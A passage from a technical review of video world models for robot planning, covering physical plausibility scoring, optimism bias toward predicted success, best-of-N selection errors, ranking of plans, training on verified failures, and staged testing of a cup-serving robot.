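Yuan and colleagues tested this on PhysicsIQ, which compares generated continuations with films of real physical events. Given a 3-second clip, the video model MAGI-1 scored 55.2 out of 100. Keeping the best of 16 videos raised the score to 60.3, and adding steering raised it to 62.0. Selection alone thus accounted for about three quarters of the gain, while steering alone scored 55.0 and helped only when combined with selection. Open vision-language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were poor selectors and sometimes lowered the score. People also judged WMReward's videos more plausible than those generated without it.

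The search is far too slow for a robot that has to react. One MAGI-1 video takes over four minutes on eight data-centre processors, and generating 16 steered videos one after another would take almost six hours. V-JEPA 2 also never receives the instruction. On another benchmark, choosing the best of eight MAGI-1 videos raised the share that passed a physics test from 25% to 33% but lowered the share that followed the prompt from 54% to 45%. A video in which the robot leaves the cup alone is probably easy to predict, so a builder would have to combine WMReward with a score for the task.

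Plausibility also does not guarantee that a robot can carry out the motion. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.03 between automatic plausibility scores and task success across 11 systems. Their published averages for human ratings give a correlation of about 0.64, so people may notice relevant faults that the automatic scores don't reflect. Neither Zhao's group nor Yuan's tested whether WMReward improves a robot's success.

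In *Predictive Structure Improves Video Diffusion Dynamics*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), from the University of Texas at Austin and its partners, use V-JEPA 2 during training instead, which avoids the search at run time. Their method, Latent Dynamics Optimization, trains the generator's internal features to change over time as V-JEPA predicts. It then applies group-relative reinforcement learning, as EVA does, but the reward is V-JEPA's score for how predictable the motion is. In their examples, apples fall instead of floating and books stay on tables. Whether a robot could execute the improved videos more reliably is still an open question.

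The trained generator may have learned to exploit V-JEPA's errors, so a builder should check it with a separate measure, such as the rigidity of the arm.

### Contact, friction and force

Two grasps can look identical and need very different forces. To hold a 300-gram cup of water between two fingers, the friction at both contacts must support its weight:

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

$N$ is the force from each finger, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $m$ is the cup's mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With dry fingers and $\mu = 0.5$, each finger must press with about 2.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.2, each must press with about 7.4 newtons. A robot that copies only the finger positions cannot tell which case applies, and may drop the wet cup or crush a fragile one.

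None of these remedies solves the problem. WMReward checks whether motion is predictable, and Yuan and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction only to a limited extent. GVP-WM's world model can learn how far a push moves a particular block, but a heavier block that looks the same would need a different push. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tests for this weakness by giving a video model the same starting image and task twice, changing only the description of a hidden property such as weight or friction, and having people judge whether the motion in each video fits its description.

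Recovering force from video is harder than detecting contact. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) separates three abilities: recognising that two things touch, following whether the force rises or falls, and estimating its size. A cup that starts to move may show that something has touched it, and a sponge that flattens may show that the force on it is growing. A rigid cup looks almost the same as the grip tightens, until it slips or breaks.

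The robot therefore has to measure force while it acts. It can close its fingers gently, lift the cup a few millimetres, and tighten its grip if a touch sensor detects slipping.

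## False predictions of success, and why choosing the best-looking future can select them

A world model can generate a flawless video of success for actions that would fail in reality, a tendency researchers call optimism bias. Suppose a policy proposes closing the gripper on a cup's handle with too little force. On the real table, the cup would slip and spill, but the world model, given the same commands, predicts that it will rise smoothly towards the guest. Every frame looks physically possible. The arm keeps its shape and its joints stay within their limits, so a check for rigidity or reach would find nothing wrong. A person comparing this video with an accurate prediction of a spill will prefer the false success, which is reasonable given what the videos show.

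### Why a model can ignore the action

Robot datasets contain mostly successes, because researchers record demonstrations to teach a task and often throw the failed attempts away. A model trained on them learns that a gripper near a cup usually leads to a cup in the air. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe the model's predictions as the product of two factors:

$$p(\hat v \mid o, a) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(\hat v \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(\hat v \mid o, a)$$

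The first factor is how likely a future $\hat v$ is given only the starting image $o$, and the second is how much the action $a$ changes that likelihood. Suppose 97% of the training videos that start this way end in success, and the model has learned only that weak grips are ten times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. A weak grip then lowers the odds of success from 97:3 to 97:30. The model still predicts success 76% of the time, even if a grip this weak would always drop the cup.

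The model may be able to fit the data without using the action. If the demonstrators always did the same thing in a given scene, the image determines the action, $a = \pi(o)$. Any predictor $f(o,a)$ can then be replaced by $h(o) = f(o, \pi(o))$, which uses only the image and fits the data equally well. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *World Models Dream of Success* for a simple model that predicts success or failure.

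They also show that data containing both a successful and a failed action from the same starting point would remove the shortcut. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. Its loss is lowest when that probability is 50%, which gives $\log 2$ per example, or about 1.39 for the pair. A predictor that uses the action can bring this loss close to zero. The proof shows that ordinary demonstrations allow the shortcut, but not that a large video model takes it.

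### Twelve models and six ways to fail

MiraBench, which appeared in May 2026, tests world models at three levels. The first is physics, meaning whether objects keep their shape and identity and move plausibly. The second is whether the robot in the video follows an ordinary command, handling the right object and completing the task. At the third level, MiraBench changes an action that worked into one that should fail, and tests whether the model still shows it succeeding. The six kinds of failure are gripping too weakly, releasing too early, letting the object slip on the way, shaking on contact, tilting the wrist and overshooting the approach.

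Yang and colleagues collected 16,704 human judgments of 906 generated videos and used them to validate automated judges, which agreed with people more than 85% of the time. These judges then scored 12 model configurations. The optimism rate in the table is the share of failing actions for which the model showed success.

| Model | Input | Ordinary tasks completed | Optimism rate |
|---|---|---|---|
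| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | Motor commands | 14% | 51% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion | Motor commands | 18% | 87% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2 billion | Motor commands | 92% | 77% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14 billion | Motor commands | 92% | 87% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2 billion | Motor commands | 68% | 83% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion | Motor commands | 54% | 85% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion | Text | 76% | 69% |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | Text | 58% | 13% |
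| Wan 2.2, 5 billion | Text | 92% | 44% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 44% |
| WanX | Text | 70% | 54% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 64% |

The models that receive motor commands showed success for 51% to 87% of the failing actions. Most of the text models had lower rates, but their test was arguably easier because the instruction describes the failure in words. A low rate can also result from poor video quality. In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues found that the quality of Wan 2.1's videos limited its ability to show a recognisable success.

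The GR1 versions were trained further on recordings of a humanoid robot called GR-1, most of which showed successful attempts. This made the smaller DreamDojo far better at ordinary tasks, but also more likely to predict success for actions that fail. Larger models made this error at least as often as smaller ones. Almost all the published scores are multiples of 1/39, so each model was probably tested on about 39 failing actions, and differences of less than about 20 points could be due to chance.

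MiraBench infers from basic physics that its altered actions fail, without executing them. This could inflate the optimism rates. When Xu and colleagues executed 1,680 action sequences with the same six kinds of alteration in simulation, 1,196 succeeded. Many of their alterations were mild, so the share of altered actions that would succeed in MiraBench is probably lower, but some of the predictions of success it counts as optimistic may be correct.

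Optimism also depends on how familiar the actions are. *GreenWAM* (2026) reviewed 20 failures of its world action model in familiar scenes. In 19 of them, the model had correctly predicted the failure, such as a block that the gripper never released, but the policy executed the action anyway. A scorer that evaluated the predictions could have rejected those actions. In scenes with changed surroundings, 13 of 20 failures came from the model's perception of the scene, and some predictions did not match what happened. Optimism bias may therefore be small when a robot only checks its policy's usual actions in a usual scene, but it will be larger when a planner searches for better actions.

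### Training on failures that really happened

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues published CureWM, a method for repairing a world model that someone else has already trained. They start with a successful demonstration and leave its actions unchanged up to a chosen moment, such as the grasp. From then on, they alter the actions in one of MiraBench's six ways, at several strengths. A simulator or a real robot executes the altered sequence from the same starting position, and the researchers record whether the task succeeded. They keep both successes and failures, and train the model on these recordings alongside its original data, with the same architecture and loss.

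For the main simulated tests, the researchers repaired Cosmos Policy, which predicts a value as well as future images. They added 242 verified failures and 580 altered runs that still succeeded to its training data. They counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. A model with the same amount of extra training on the original data predicted success for 80% of 484 failing actions from LIBERO-Goal, one of the LIBERO task sets. The main repaired model did so for 30%. Three more training runs, some of different length, gave higher rates, and all four averaged 38%.

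A false acceptance is a prediction of success for a failing plan, and a false rejection is a prediction of failure for a plan that would have worked. The false rejection rate rose from 31% to 38%. Because a model can always reduce one kind of error by making more of the other, the researchers also measured how well it tells the two outcomes apart. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful action receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.74, so the repaired model had become better at distinguishing outcomes as well as more pessimistic. False rejections rose most for tilted wrists, from 35% to 68% of the runs that had succeeded, which could lead a robot serving water to refuse many harmless tilts.

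The optimism rate can mislead when reported alone. On LIBERO-10, another set of tasks, the repaired model predicted success for only 2.5% of failing actions, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successful ones, and its AUROC was 0.49, about chance. The repair had used no failures from those tasks, and the model had predicted failure almost as often before it. The repair also used no failures from two other sets of tasks, but AUROC on them improved from 0.52 to 0.63 and from 0.47 to 0.59.

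Most of the LIBERO-Goal test was also not fully independent, because only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations absent from the original training data. Optimism on those 53 failures fell from 28% to 11%, but they came from just three demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues repaired Ctrl-World, a video world model that takes robot actions as input, for a task in which a real arm picks up and places a cup. An automatic measure classified each prediction by whether its ending looked more like a recorded success or a recorded failure. When trained only on successes, the model predicted success-like endings for 27 of 30 failing action sequences. After the repair, it did so for 10. Human raters watched the predictions for 15 of these sequences without knowing which model had made them. They saw success in 8 videos from before the repair and in none from after it. The automatic measure had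 counted 13 and 6 for the same sequences, so it overstates how often the model falsely predicts success, but both measures show a large improvement. The study did not establish that repairing the model for the cup helps with picking up a cube.

The kind of failure in the training data seems to matter more than the number. Xu and colleagues compared 140 altered demonstrations that failed with 140 ordinary failures of the robot's own policy, keeping the other training data the same. The average difference between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the ordinary failures. One likely reason is that an altered demonstration shares its opening with a successful run, so the model can learn what made the difference, but the two sets also differed in other ways. When the researchers labelled every altered run as a failure without checking,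 the model gave low values to successful actions too, which shows why the execution step is necessary.

Better predictions did not reliably improve the robot's performance. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, one repaired version of Cosmos Policy opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 before the repair. Its successes at closing a double door fell from 30 to 23. Cosmos Policy uses the same network for prediction and action, so training on failed runs can teach it to imitate them. Leaving the failed actions out of the action loss brought the results to 20 and 30, and longer training brought them to 26 and 29. Xu and colleagues also found no statistically established benefit when the robot used the repaired values for best-of-N selection.

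### What a biased filter does to a set of plans

Suppose a robot rejects every plan that its world model predicts will fail. If a share $g$ of the proposed plans would succeed, and the filter accepts a share $A_{\text{good}}$ of the good plans and $A_{\text{bad}}$ of the bad ones, the share of good plans among those it accepts is

$$\frac{g\,A_{\text{good}}}{g\,A_{\text{good}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{bad}}}$$

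The false rejection and optimism rates from LIBERO-Goal supply the two acceptance rates.

| Filter | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Good plans among accepted, if half are good | Good plans among accepted, if 10% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Before repair | 69% | 80% | 46% | 9% |
| After repair | 62% | 30% | 67% | 19% |

Before the repair, the filter accepts bad plans more readily than good ones, so the robot would do better to pick a plan at random. After the repair, the filter helps, but a third of the accepted plans still fail when half of the proposals are bad. If the false acceptance rate were the four-run average of 38% instead of 30%, and the false rejection rate stayed the same, 62% of the accepted plans would be good.

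The last column shows that on a hard task, where only one proposal in ten would work, four out of five plans that pass the repaired filter will still fail. On LIBERO-10, the repaired model accepted a smaller share of successful runs (about 2 of 331) than of failing ones (about 9 of 359). Despite its very low optimism rate, only about 19% of the plans it accepted would be good if good and bad plans were equally common.

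A preference scorer applied after the filter cannot correct these errors, because it evaluates the same false predictions. Suppose one video shows a perfect handle grasp that would drop the cup in reality, and another correctly shows a slightly awkward grasp that works. A scorer that accurately rates what each video shows will choose the first.

### How choosing the highest score magnifies the error

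A scorer whose errors average zero can still overrate the plan the robot chooses. Suppose $N$ plans have the same true value $R$, and each plan's score is $R$ plus an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The robot executes the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the most favourable error. If the errors are normally distributed, that score is too high by about $1.4\sigma$ on average when $N = 8$ and $2.5\sigma$ when $N = 100$. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

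As long as the plans really are equal, the inflated score does no harm to the choice itself, though it may lead the robot to act when it should have asked for help. When the plans differ, the errors compete with the real differences. If true values vary between plans with standard deviation $\tau$, and both the values and the errors are normally distributed, the real part of the winner's lead over the average is

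$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If the scoring errors are as large as the real differences between plans, half of the top plan's lead over the average is real. If the errors are three times as large, a tenth of the lead is real, so a plan that scores far above the others is probably only slightly better than average.

With normally distributed errors, a larger $N$ still improves the choice slightly on average. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 30% of plans would succeed, 65% would fail and look like failures, and 5% would fail but are predicted to succeed perfectly, so they outscore every other plan. The robot succeeds only if its candidates include at least one good plan and no false successes, which has probability $0.95^N - 0.65^N$.

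| Number of candidates | Inflation of the winner's score when plans are equal | Success rate with 5% false successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 4 | 1.0 σ | 64% |
| 6 | 1.3 σ | 66% |
| 8 | 1.4 σ | 63% |
| 16 | 1.8 σ | 44% |
| 100 | 2.5 σ | 0.6% |

Beyond six candidates, the risk of including a false success grows faster than the chance of including a good plan. With 100 candidates, the robot almost always executes one of the plans its world model predicts least accurately.

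### Planners that found the model's mistakes

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, measured this effect in simulation. Their world models predict compressed image features and are not diffusion models, but the planning problem is the same. The planner looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image. When a plan failed, the researchers used the model to score a solution they knew would work. If the predicted result of the known solution was closer to the goal than that of every plan the planner had tried, the planner had not found the solution. If the predicted result of some failing plan was as close or closer, the model had ranked the plans wrongly.

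In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, 29 of one model's 34 failures occurred because the planner missed a good plan. On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, all 67 of the same model's failures involved a wrong ranking. The model predicted a cost of 0.58 for the known solutions, whose true cost was zero, but only 0.32 for the planner's own choices. When executed, the failing plans with the lowest predicted cost all turned out worse than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3.

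The cost function itself was sound. It separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when computed from images of what really happened, but only 0.54 when computed from the model's predictions. Jia and colleagues also used the model to choose among 30 recorded motions in each of 168 new tasks. At least one motion worked in 95% of the tasks, but the model's choice worked in only 50%, compared with 45% for a random choice.

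A larger search did not solve the problem. With four times as many samples, the planner found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. On the block task, where the model's predictions were better, the same change raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. A second world model improved on Metaworld, from 27 to 34 successes, though that gain could be chance.

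Which failure occurs depends on the quality of the model as well as the kind of task. Jia and colleagues kept the block task the same and stored the first model's numbers at lower and lower precision. A planner that started from recorded demonstrations solved 86 of 96 tasks at full precision, 44 at 5 bits and none at 3 bits. On a separate set of tasks, wrong rankings caused 22% of the ordinary planner's failures at full precision and all of them at 3 bits.

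Planning with a diffusion model can also fail because the scorer does not rank a good future highest. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Visual Quality*, using Cosmos Policy in RoboCasa. At each of 48 decision points, they generated 16 candidates, reset the simulator to the same state before executing each one, and then let the policy finish the task. Choosing at random would have succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing a candidate that worked whenever there was one would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. Choosing by the model's own value or with a vision-language model reached 66.7%, and choosing by image similarity reached 68.8%.

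At 42 of the 48 decision points, the choice made no difference because all 16 candidates succeeded or all 16 failed. The comparison therefore rests on six cases, too few to show that the scorers were worse than chance. In a second experiment, with 64 decision points, choosing by the model's value succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 50.2% for random choice and 59.4% for perfect choice. Yuan and colleagues used the released model without further training, whereas Cosmos Policy reported planning gains on difficult real tasks after training the model on recordings that included failures.

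### Ranking plans correctly

A planner needs its model to put plans in the right order, and a model can be accurate in many respects without doing so. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, call this requirement decision-metric alignment. For every pair of plans $i$ and $j$, the predicted cost must satisfy

$$c_{\text{pred}}(a_i) < c_{\text{pred}}(a_j) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; c_{\text{real}}(a_i) < c_{\text{real}}(a_j)$$

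The property concerns whether the model's cost agrees with what happens in the environment. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with human preferences.

If each predicted cost may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the model is certain to order two plans correctly only if their real costs differ by more than $2\epsilon$. For example, a model that predicts the gripper's final distance from the handle to within 1 cm will correctly order plans that end 1 cm and 5 cm from the handle, but may misorder plans that end 1 cm and 2 cm from it. After a good search, the planner has to choose between plans like the second pair, whose real costs are close.

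Wang and colleagues measured this on the simulated T-block task, using a planner and a world model that predicts compressed features. They executed the candidate plans and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and real costs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.40 for the random plans at the start of the search, 0.23 halfway through, and 0.04 among the planner's final candidates. A test on random plans alone would therefore overstate the model's reliability when the planner makes its choice.

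They then trained the model to infer actions from changes in the scene and from the goal. This raised the correlation for random plans to 0.54 and the success rate from 49% to 93%, although linear tests of what information the features contained gave nearly the same results as before. The correlation among the final candidates remained close to zero. If all of these candidates are good, ranking them at random does little harm to task success. It could still matter for preferences, since two plans that both pick up the cup may differ in the way the guest cares about.

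### Videos that follow the wrong commands

Optimism bias is one case of a broader fault, in which the predicted motion does not match the commands. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested six models trained on expert demonstrations. It ran 1,750 action sequences in a simulator and compared the hand's path there with its path in the generated video. Some sequences repeated the expert's actions. Others were slightly altered, started from a different position, came from a learned policy, or were sampled broadly from the movements the robot could make.

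All six models did worse when the actions differed from the expert's. Path error, in a measure that also includes rotation, rose by 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres, and the share of videos with serious visual faults rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some of the wrong videos looked normal, so checking image quality would not have revealed that the arm's motion did not match the commands. An error of a few centimetres could easily make a missed handle look like a successful grasp.

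Training on a wider range of actions improved all six models. Chen and colleagues also trained their own model, WorldSync, on pairs of runs that began with the same image but used different actions, $A$ and $B$. From the same starting noise, the difference between the model's two outputs should match the difference between the two real videos:

$$L = \big\| (v_\theta^A - v_\theta^B) - (x^B - x^A) \big\|^2$$

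Here $v_\theta$ is the velocity that the flow-matching model estimates and $x$ is the real video in compressed form. The order of $A$ and $B$ is reversed on the right because this model's velocity points from the video towards the noise. A model that ignores the action gives the same output for both, so its loss is the full difference between the videos. On ten tasks, adding this loss lowered the path error from 2.0 to 1.8 centimetres. Adding a second loss, which required the model's internal features to predict the hand's movement, lowered the error further to 1.4 centimetres.

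### A policy that trains inside a flawed model

Some developers use a world model as a simulator and train the robot's policy in it by reinforcement learning. The policy learns whatever earns a reward in the simulation, including actions that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. A planner misled by such an error makes one bad choice, but a policy can learn to repeat it. Similarly, EVA's training drifted towards videos of arms that hardly moved.

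Chen and colleagues compared policies trained on videos from two world models, their own WorldSync and a version of Ctrl-World trained on expert demonstrations. They tested the policies on four real tasks, with 25 trials each.

| Task | Before training | After training with Ctrl-World | After training with WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Pack a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
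| Move bread from a toaster | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Put pens in a holder | 72% | 64% | 88% |

The policy trained with Ctrl-World became worse at one task, but the drop from 72% to 64% is a difference of only two trials. Training with WorldSync gave higher success on all four tasks, which is a more convincing result. A filter had already removed generated runs whose motion did not fit their commands, so these results do not show how a policy trained on every prediction would perform.

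The training in *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is designed to leave the policy fewer prediction errors to exploit. Many of the simulated runs begin close to the difficult moment, such as just before the grasp, so that errors have less time to build up. *WoVR* also collects new recordings partway through training and retrains the world model on them, because the improved policy takes actions that the world model has not seen.

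Jiang and colleagues started with a policy trained on one demonstration of each task and used 2,500 recorded runs per set of tasks. Average success on LIBERO rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method that treats the world model as a fixed simulator. They also used a better video model than the earlier method, so the precautions may account for only part of the difference.

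### Reducing the risk

Failure data address the cause most directly, and several groups have found that they help. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a world model trained further on alternative actions and their results. Before this training, the line relating predicted success rate ($y$) to real success rate ($x$) was $y = 0.919x + 0.087$. The model would therefore predict about 18% success for a policy that really succeeded 10% of the time, but about 91% for one that succeeded 90% of the time. The added training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

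*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) identifies failures that almost succeed as particularly hard for world models, because a small error in the action decides the outcome. It trains its model to predict success or failure together with the video. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses matched pairs of successful and failed runs for a similar purpose. For the cup, recordings of grips that were just strong enough or slightly too weak would be more useful than recordings of an arm that missed the table.

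A model trained on failures can be very good at comparing policies and still be poor at choosing between plans. The world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) predicted success rates for six policies that had a correlation of 0.98 with the real rates. Each rate was an average over 90 runs, so errors on individual runs could cancel out, but they cannot cancel out when the model is used to choose between eight plans for one cup.

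Averaging the scores of several independently trained models reduces the errors that are peculiar to each. If $M$ models each have errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

With four models, this is half of $\sigma$ if their errors are unrelated, but 92% of $\sigma$ if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Optimism bias is likely to be strongly correlated across models, since models trained on the same successful demonstrations tend to predict the same successes. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports that combining several models selected better actions than single models in 12 of 18 configurations. Combining models also improved the success rate in 6 of 9 tests in which the robot replanned as it went. The combination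 outperformed one model trained three times as long in 14 of the 18 configurations, so using the computing time to train separate models seems worthwhile.

A cautious score lowers a plan's rating when the predictions disagree, for example by subtracting their standard deviation from their mean. A plan with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 0.6 and loses to a plan with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which scores 0.75. Cosmos Policy's majority mean does the reverse, since it drops the minority of values that disagree. Another cautious method scores a plan by the average of its worst predicted outcomes. In *D-JEPA* (2026), this method gave almost the same results as ordinary averaging.

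Penalising uncertainty works only if the model's predictions differ. If every prediction shows the weak grip lifting the cup, the standard deviation is zero and the plan keeps its high score. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trained a separate model to recognise unreliable predictions and gave those less weight in reinforcement learning. This improved success on LIBERO, but the separate model learned from hand-designed signals, such as inconsistent depth, and could miss a false success that has none of them.

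A planner can also stay close to actions that its model has learned about. When Jia and colleagues started the search from recorded demonstrations, successes on Metaworld rose from 45 to 88 out of 112 with one world model and from 27 to 72 with the other. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) samples around the policy's own action, which reduced but did not eliminate exploitation of the world model. However, if a guest wants a grasp that the demonstrations rarely include, a planner that stays close to them would avoid it, even if the robot could do it well.

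Using fewer candidates is the simplest precaution and also saves computing time. In the example with 5% false successes, six candidates were best. With 1%, the best number would be about ten, and with none, more candidates would always be better. A builder can find the right number only by executing the chosen plans at several values of $N$ and counting how many succeed. The predicted score can't be used to find it, because the winner's score keeps rising with $N$ even after the success rate starts to fall.

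## Testing before use, and letting the robot ask or stop

Whoever decides whether the cup-serving robot may run near guests should test its parts before testing the whole. If the complete robot spills water in one trial out of ten, this result doesn't show whether the world model failed to predict the spill or the scorer gave the predicted spill a high score. The tester should start with the world model, because the scorer can only evaluate the futures it receives. The scorer follows, then the whole system in simulation, and finally the real robot. The tester should write down the acceptable error rates before each stage, because it is tempting to relax them afterwards.

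### The predictor, on plans that fail

The tester needs about as many failing plans as successful ones, all from scenes outside the model's training data. The failures should be verified, like those used for CureWM. The tester has the model predict each plan's result several times, then reports false acceptances and false rejections separately.

In 2025, 1X measured how often one of its earlier world models correctly predicted whether an attempt would succeed or fail. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The model was right 63% of the time when the task was to move an object between shelf compartments. Adding nearly seven times as much data from a simpler pick-and-drop task raised this to 71%.

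Failures from the robot's autonomous runs improved the predictions most. Without them, the model showed objects shifting into easier positions and underestimated obstacles. Failures that human operators acted out helped less because they were obviously biased. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, got better results from demonstrations altered by a program than from the policy's own failures. The two groups used different models and measures, so a test set should include both the robot's own failures and altered demonstrations.

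The tester should also include unfamiliar objects and things the camera has not yet seen. With little training data on an air fryer, 1X's model predicted that the tray and the whole appliance would come off the counter as one piece. In another test, the model had no information about a mug in the real scene, and it predicted the gripper closing on empty space.

### The scorer, on outcomes with known labels

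Developers should test the scorer first on recordings of real outcomes that people have already labelled, and then on the world model's predictions of the same outcomes. If the scorer ranks the recordings correctly but not the predictions, the world model needs improvement. If it misranks the recordings too, better predictions won't help.

The recordings should include pairs that differ only in the grasp, and the same pair with two different instructions, one of which might mention oil on the handle. Some sets should contain only bad outcomes, to check whether the scorer can reject them all. The tester should present the same outcomes in a different order. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that a vision-language model's raw answer probabilities often favoured some valid options over others.

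### The whole system inside a world model

1X estimates that fully evaluating one version of a humanoid policy in varied homes takes days to weeks. It is faster to let the policy act inside a world model. The policy receives an image and outputs an action chunk, the world model predicts the next images, and the policy responds to those. In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a world model for this purpose from a video generator with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on about 95,000 recorded robot runs, roughly 19,000 of them failures.

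Ctrl-World predicts the views from two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist, because the wrist view shows contact more clearly. Versions with a single fixed view sometimes showed an object staying still when the real robot had moved it. To keep long predictions consistent, Ctrl-World also takes in seven earlier frames and the arm's position in each. If the arm returns to an earlier position, the model can use the frame from that position to predict what the camera should show.

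Guo, Shi and colleagues ran three released policies on seven tasks, both on a real arm and inside Ctrl-World, and people judged the results. The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

| Policy | Attempted the right thing: real | In Ctrl-World | Succeeded: real | In Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 37% | 25% | 34% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 52% | 42% | 48% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 82% | 69% | 76% | 49% |

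The order of the policies is the same in every column. Within a task, Ctrl-World sometimes gave two policies the same success rate when their real rates differed, but it never reversed their order. Its success rates were too low, and they were not useful for closing a laptop, where π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time on the real robot and 5% of the time in Ctrl-World. Guo, Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to imprecise simulation of collisions, sliding and rotation, and to real policies that keep retrying after a failed attempt.

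Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) did a larger comparison at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They trained the Veo 2 video model further on robot data to predict four camera views from a sequence of robot poses. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. Across eight versions of a policy and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the predicted success rates ranked the versions accurately but were again lower than the real rates.

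To measure ranking errors, they used the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate among the wrongly ordered pairs that include it, then averages these differences over all policies. Ranking two policies that succeed 70% and 72% of the time in the wrong order therefore adds little to the average.

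The Veo-based simulator can also test scenes that nobody has physically set up. An image editor adds an object or changes the background in the first camera image, another version of Veo fills in the other three views, and the policy acts from there. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that extra objects on the table would hurt performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. Comparing the predictions with real trials using matching props gave an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. With only four conditions, unrelated numbers would reach a correlation that high about 7% of the time. The videos can also show how a policy fails. In one, the policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but went for a more familiar banana.

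### What such a test can show

Both simulators underestimated success on average, but a simulator can do that and still accept many plans that would fail. Suppose 70 of 100 plans would work, and a model predicts success for 30 of those and for 20 of the 30 that would fail. Its predicted success rate is 50%, below the true 70%, yet it accepts two-thirds of the bad plans. A low predicted success rate therefore doesn't show that a simulator is cautious or rule out the optimism bias of world models.

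Comparing policies requires a less accurate world model than judging single plans. According to 1X, a world model that is right 70% of the time can identify the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 points. If the model's errors are equally common in both directions, the predicted difference shrinks to 6 points, and identifying the better policy 90% of the time takes about 230 predictions per policy. This calculation also assumes that the model makes the same errors for both policies. If one policy has learned a motion that the model wrongly predicts will succeed, more predictions only make the wrong answer look more certain.

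A world model that generated a policy's training data can't serve as an independent test of that policy. Guo, Shi and colleagues generated 400 runs per task in the world model Ctrl-World, kept 25 to 50 successful ones and trained the policy π0.5 on them. Its success rate with unfamiliar instructions and objects rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. Testers should check a policy trained this way in a different simulator or on the real robot.

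Simulation is most useful for safety testing, since a real test might injure someone. Choromanski and colleagues used a language model to select generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When they rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same.

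Such a test can find dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. The episodes lasted only 8 seconds, so the test would have missed a spill that happened later. Contact with small objects was also often inaccurate, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

### Searching for the outcome that sampling misses

Dropping an open bag of coffee beans from a height may or may not spill them. If 5% of a world model's predictions show a spill, ten random draws will miss it 60% of the time. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search for it directly. They keep the robot's actions fixed and adjust the starting noise:

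$$\varepsilon_{\ell+1} = \varepsilon_\ell + \eta\,\nabla_\varepsilon\Big[\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}) + C(\varepsilon_\ell)\Big]$$

The first two terms come from a vision-language model that answers a question about the generated video, such as whether the beans spilled. The term $C$ keeps the noise similar to an ordinary random draw. Without it, the search could reach a spill by using noise unlike any in the world model's training, and the video might show something impossible.

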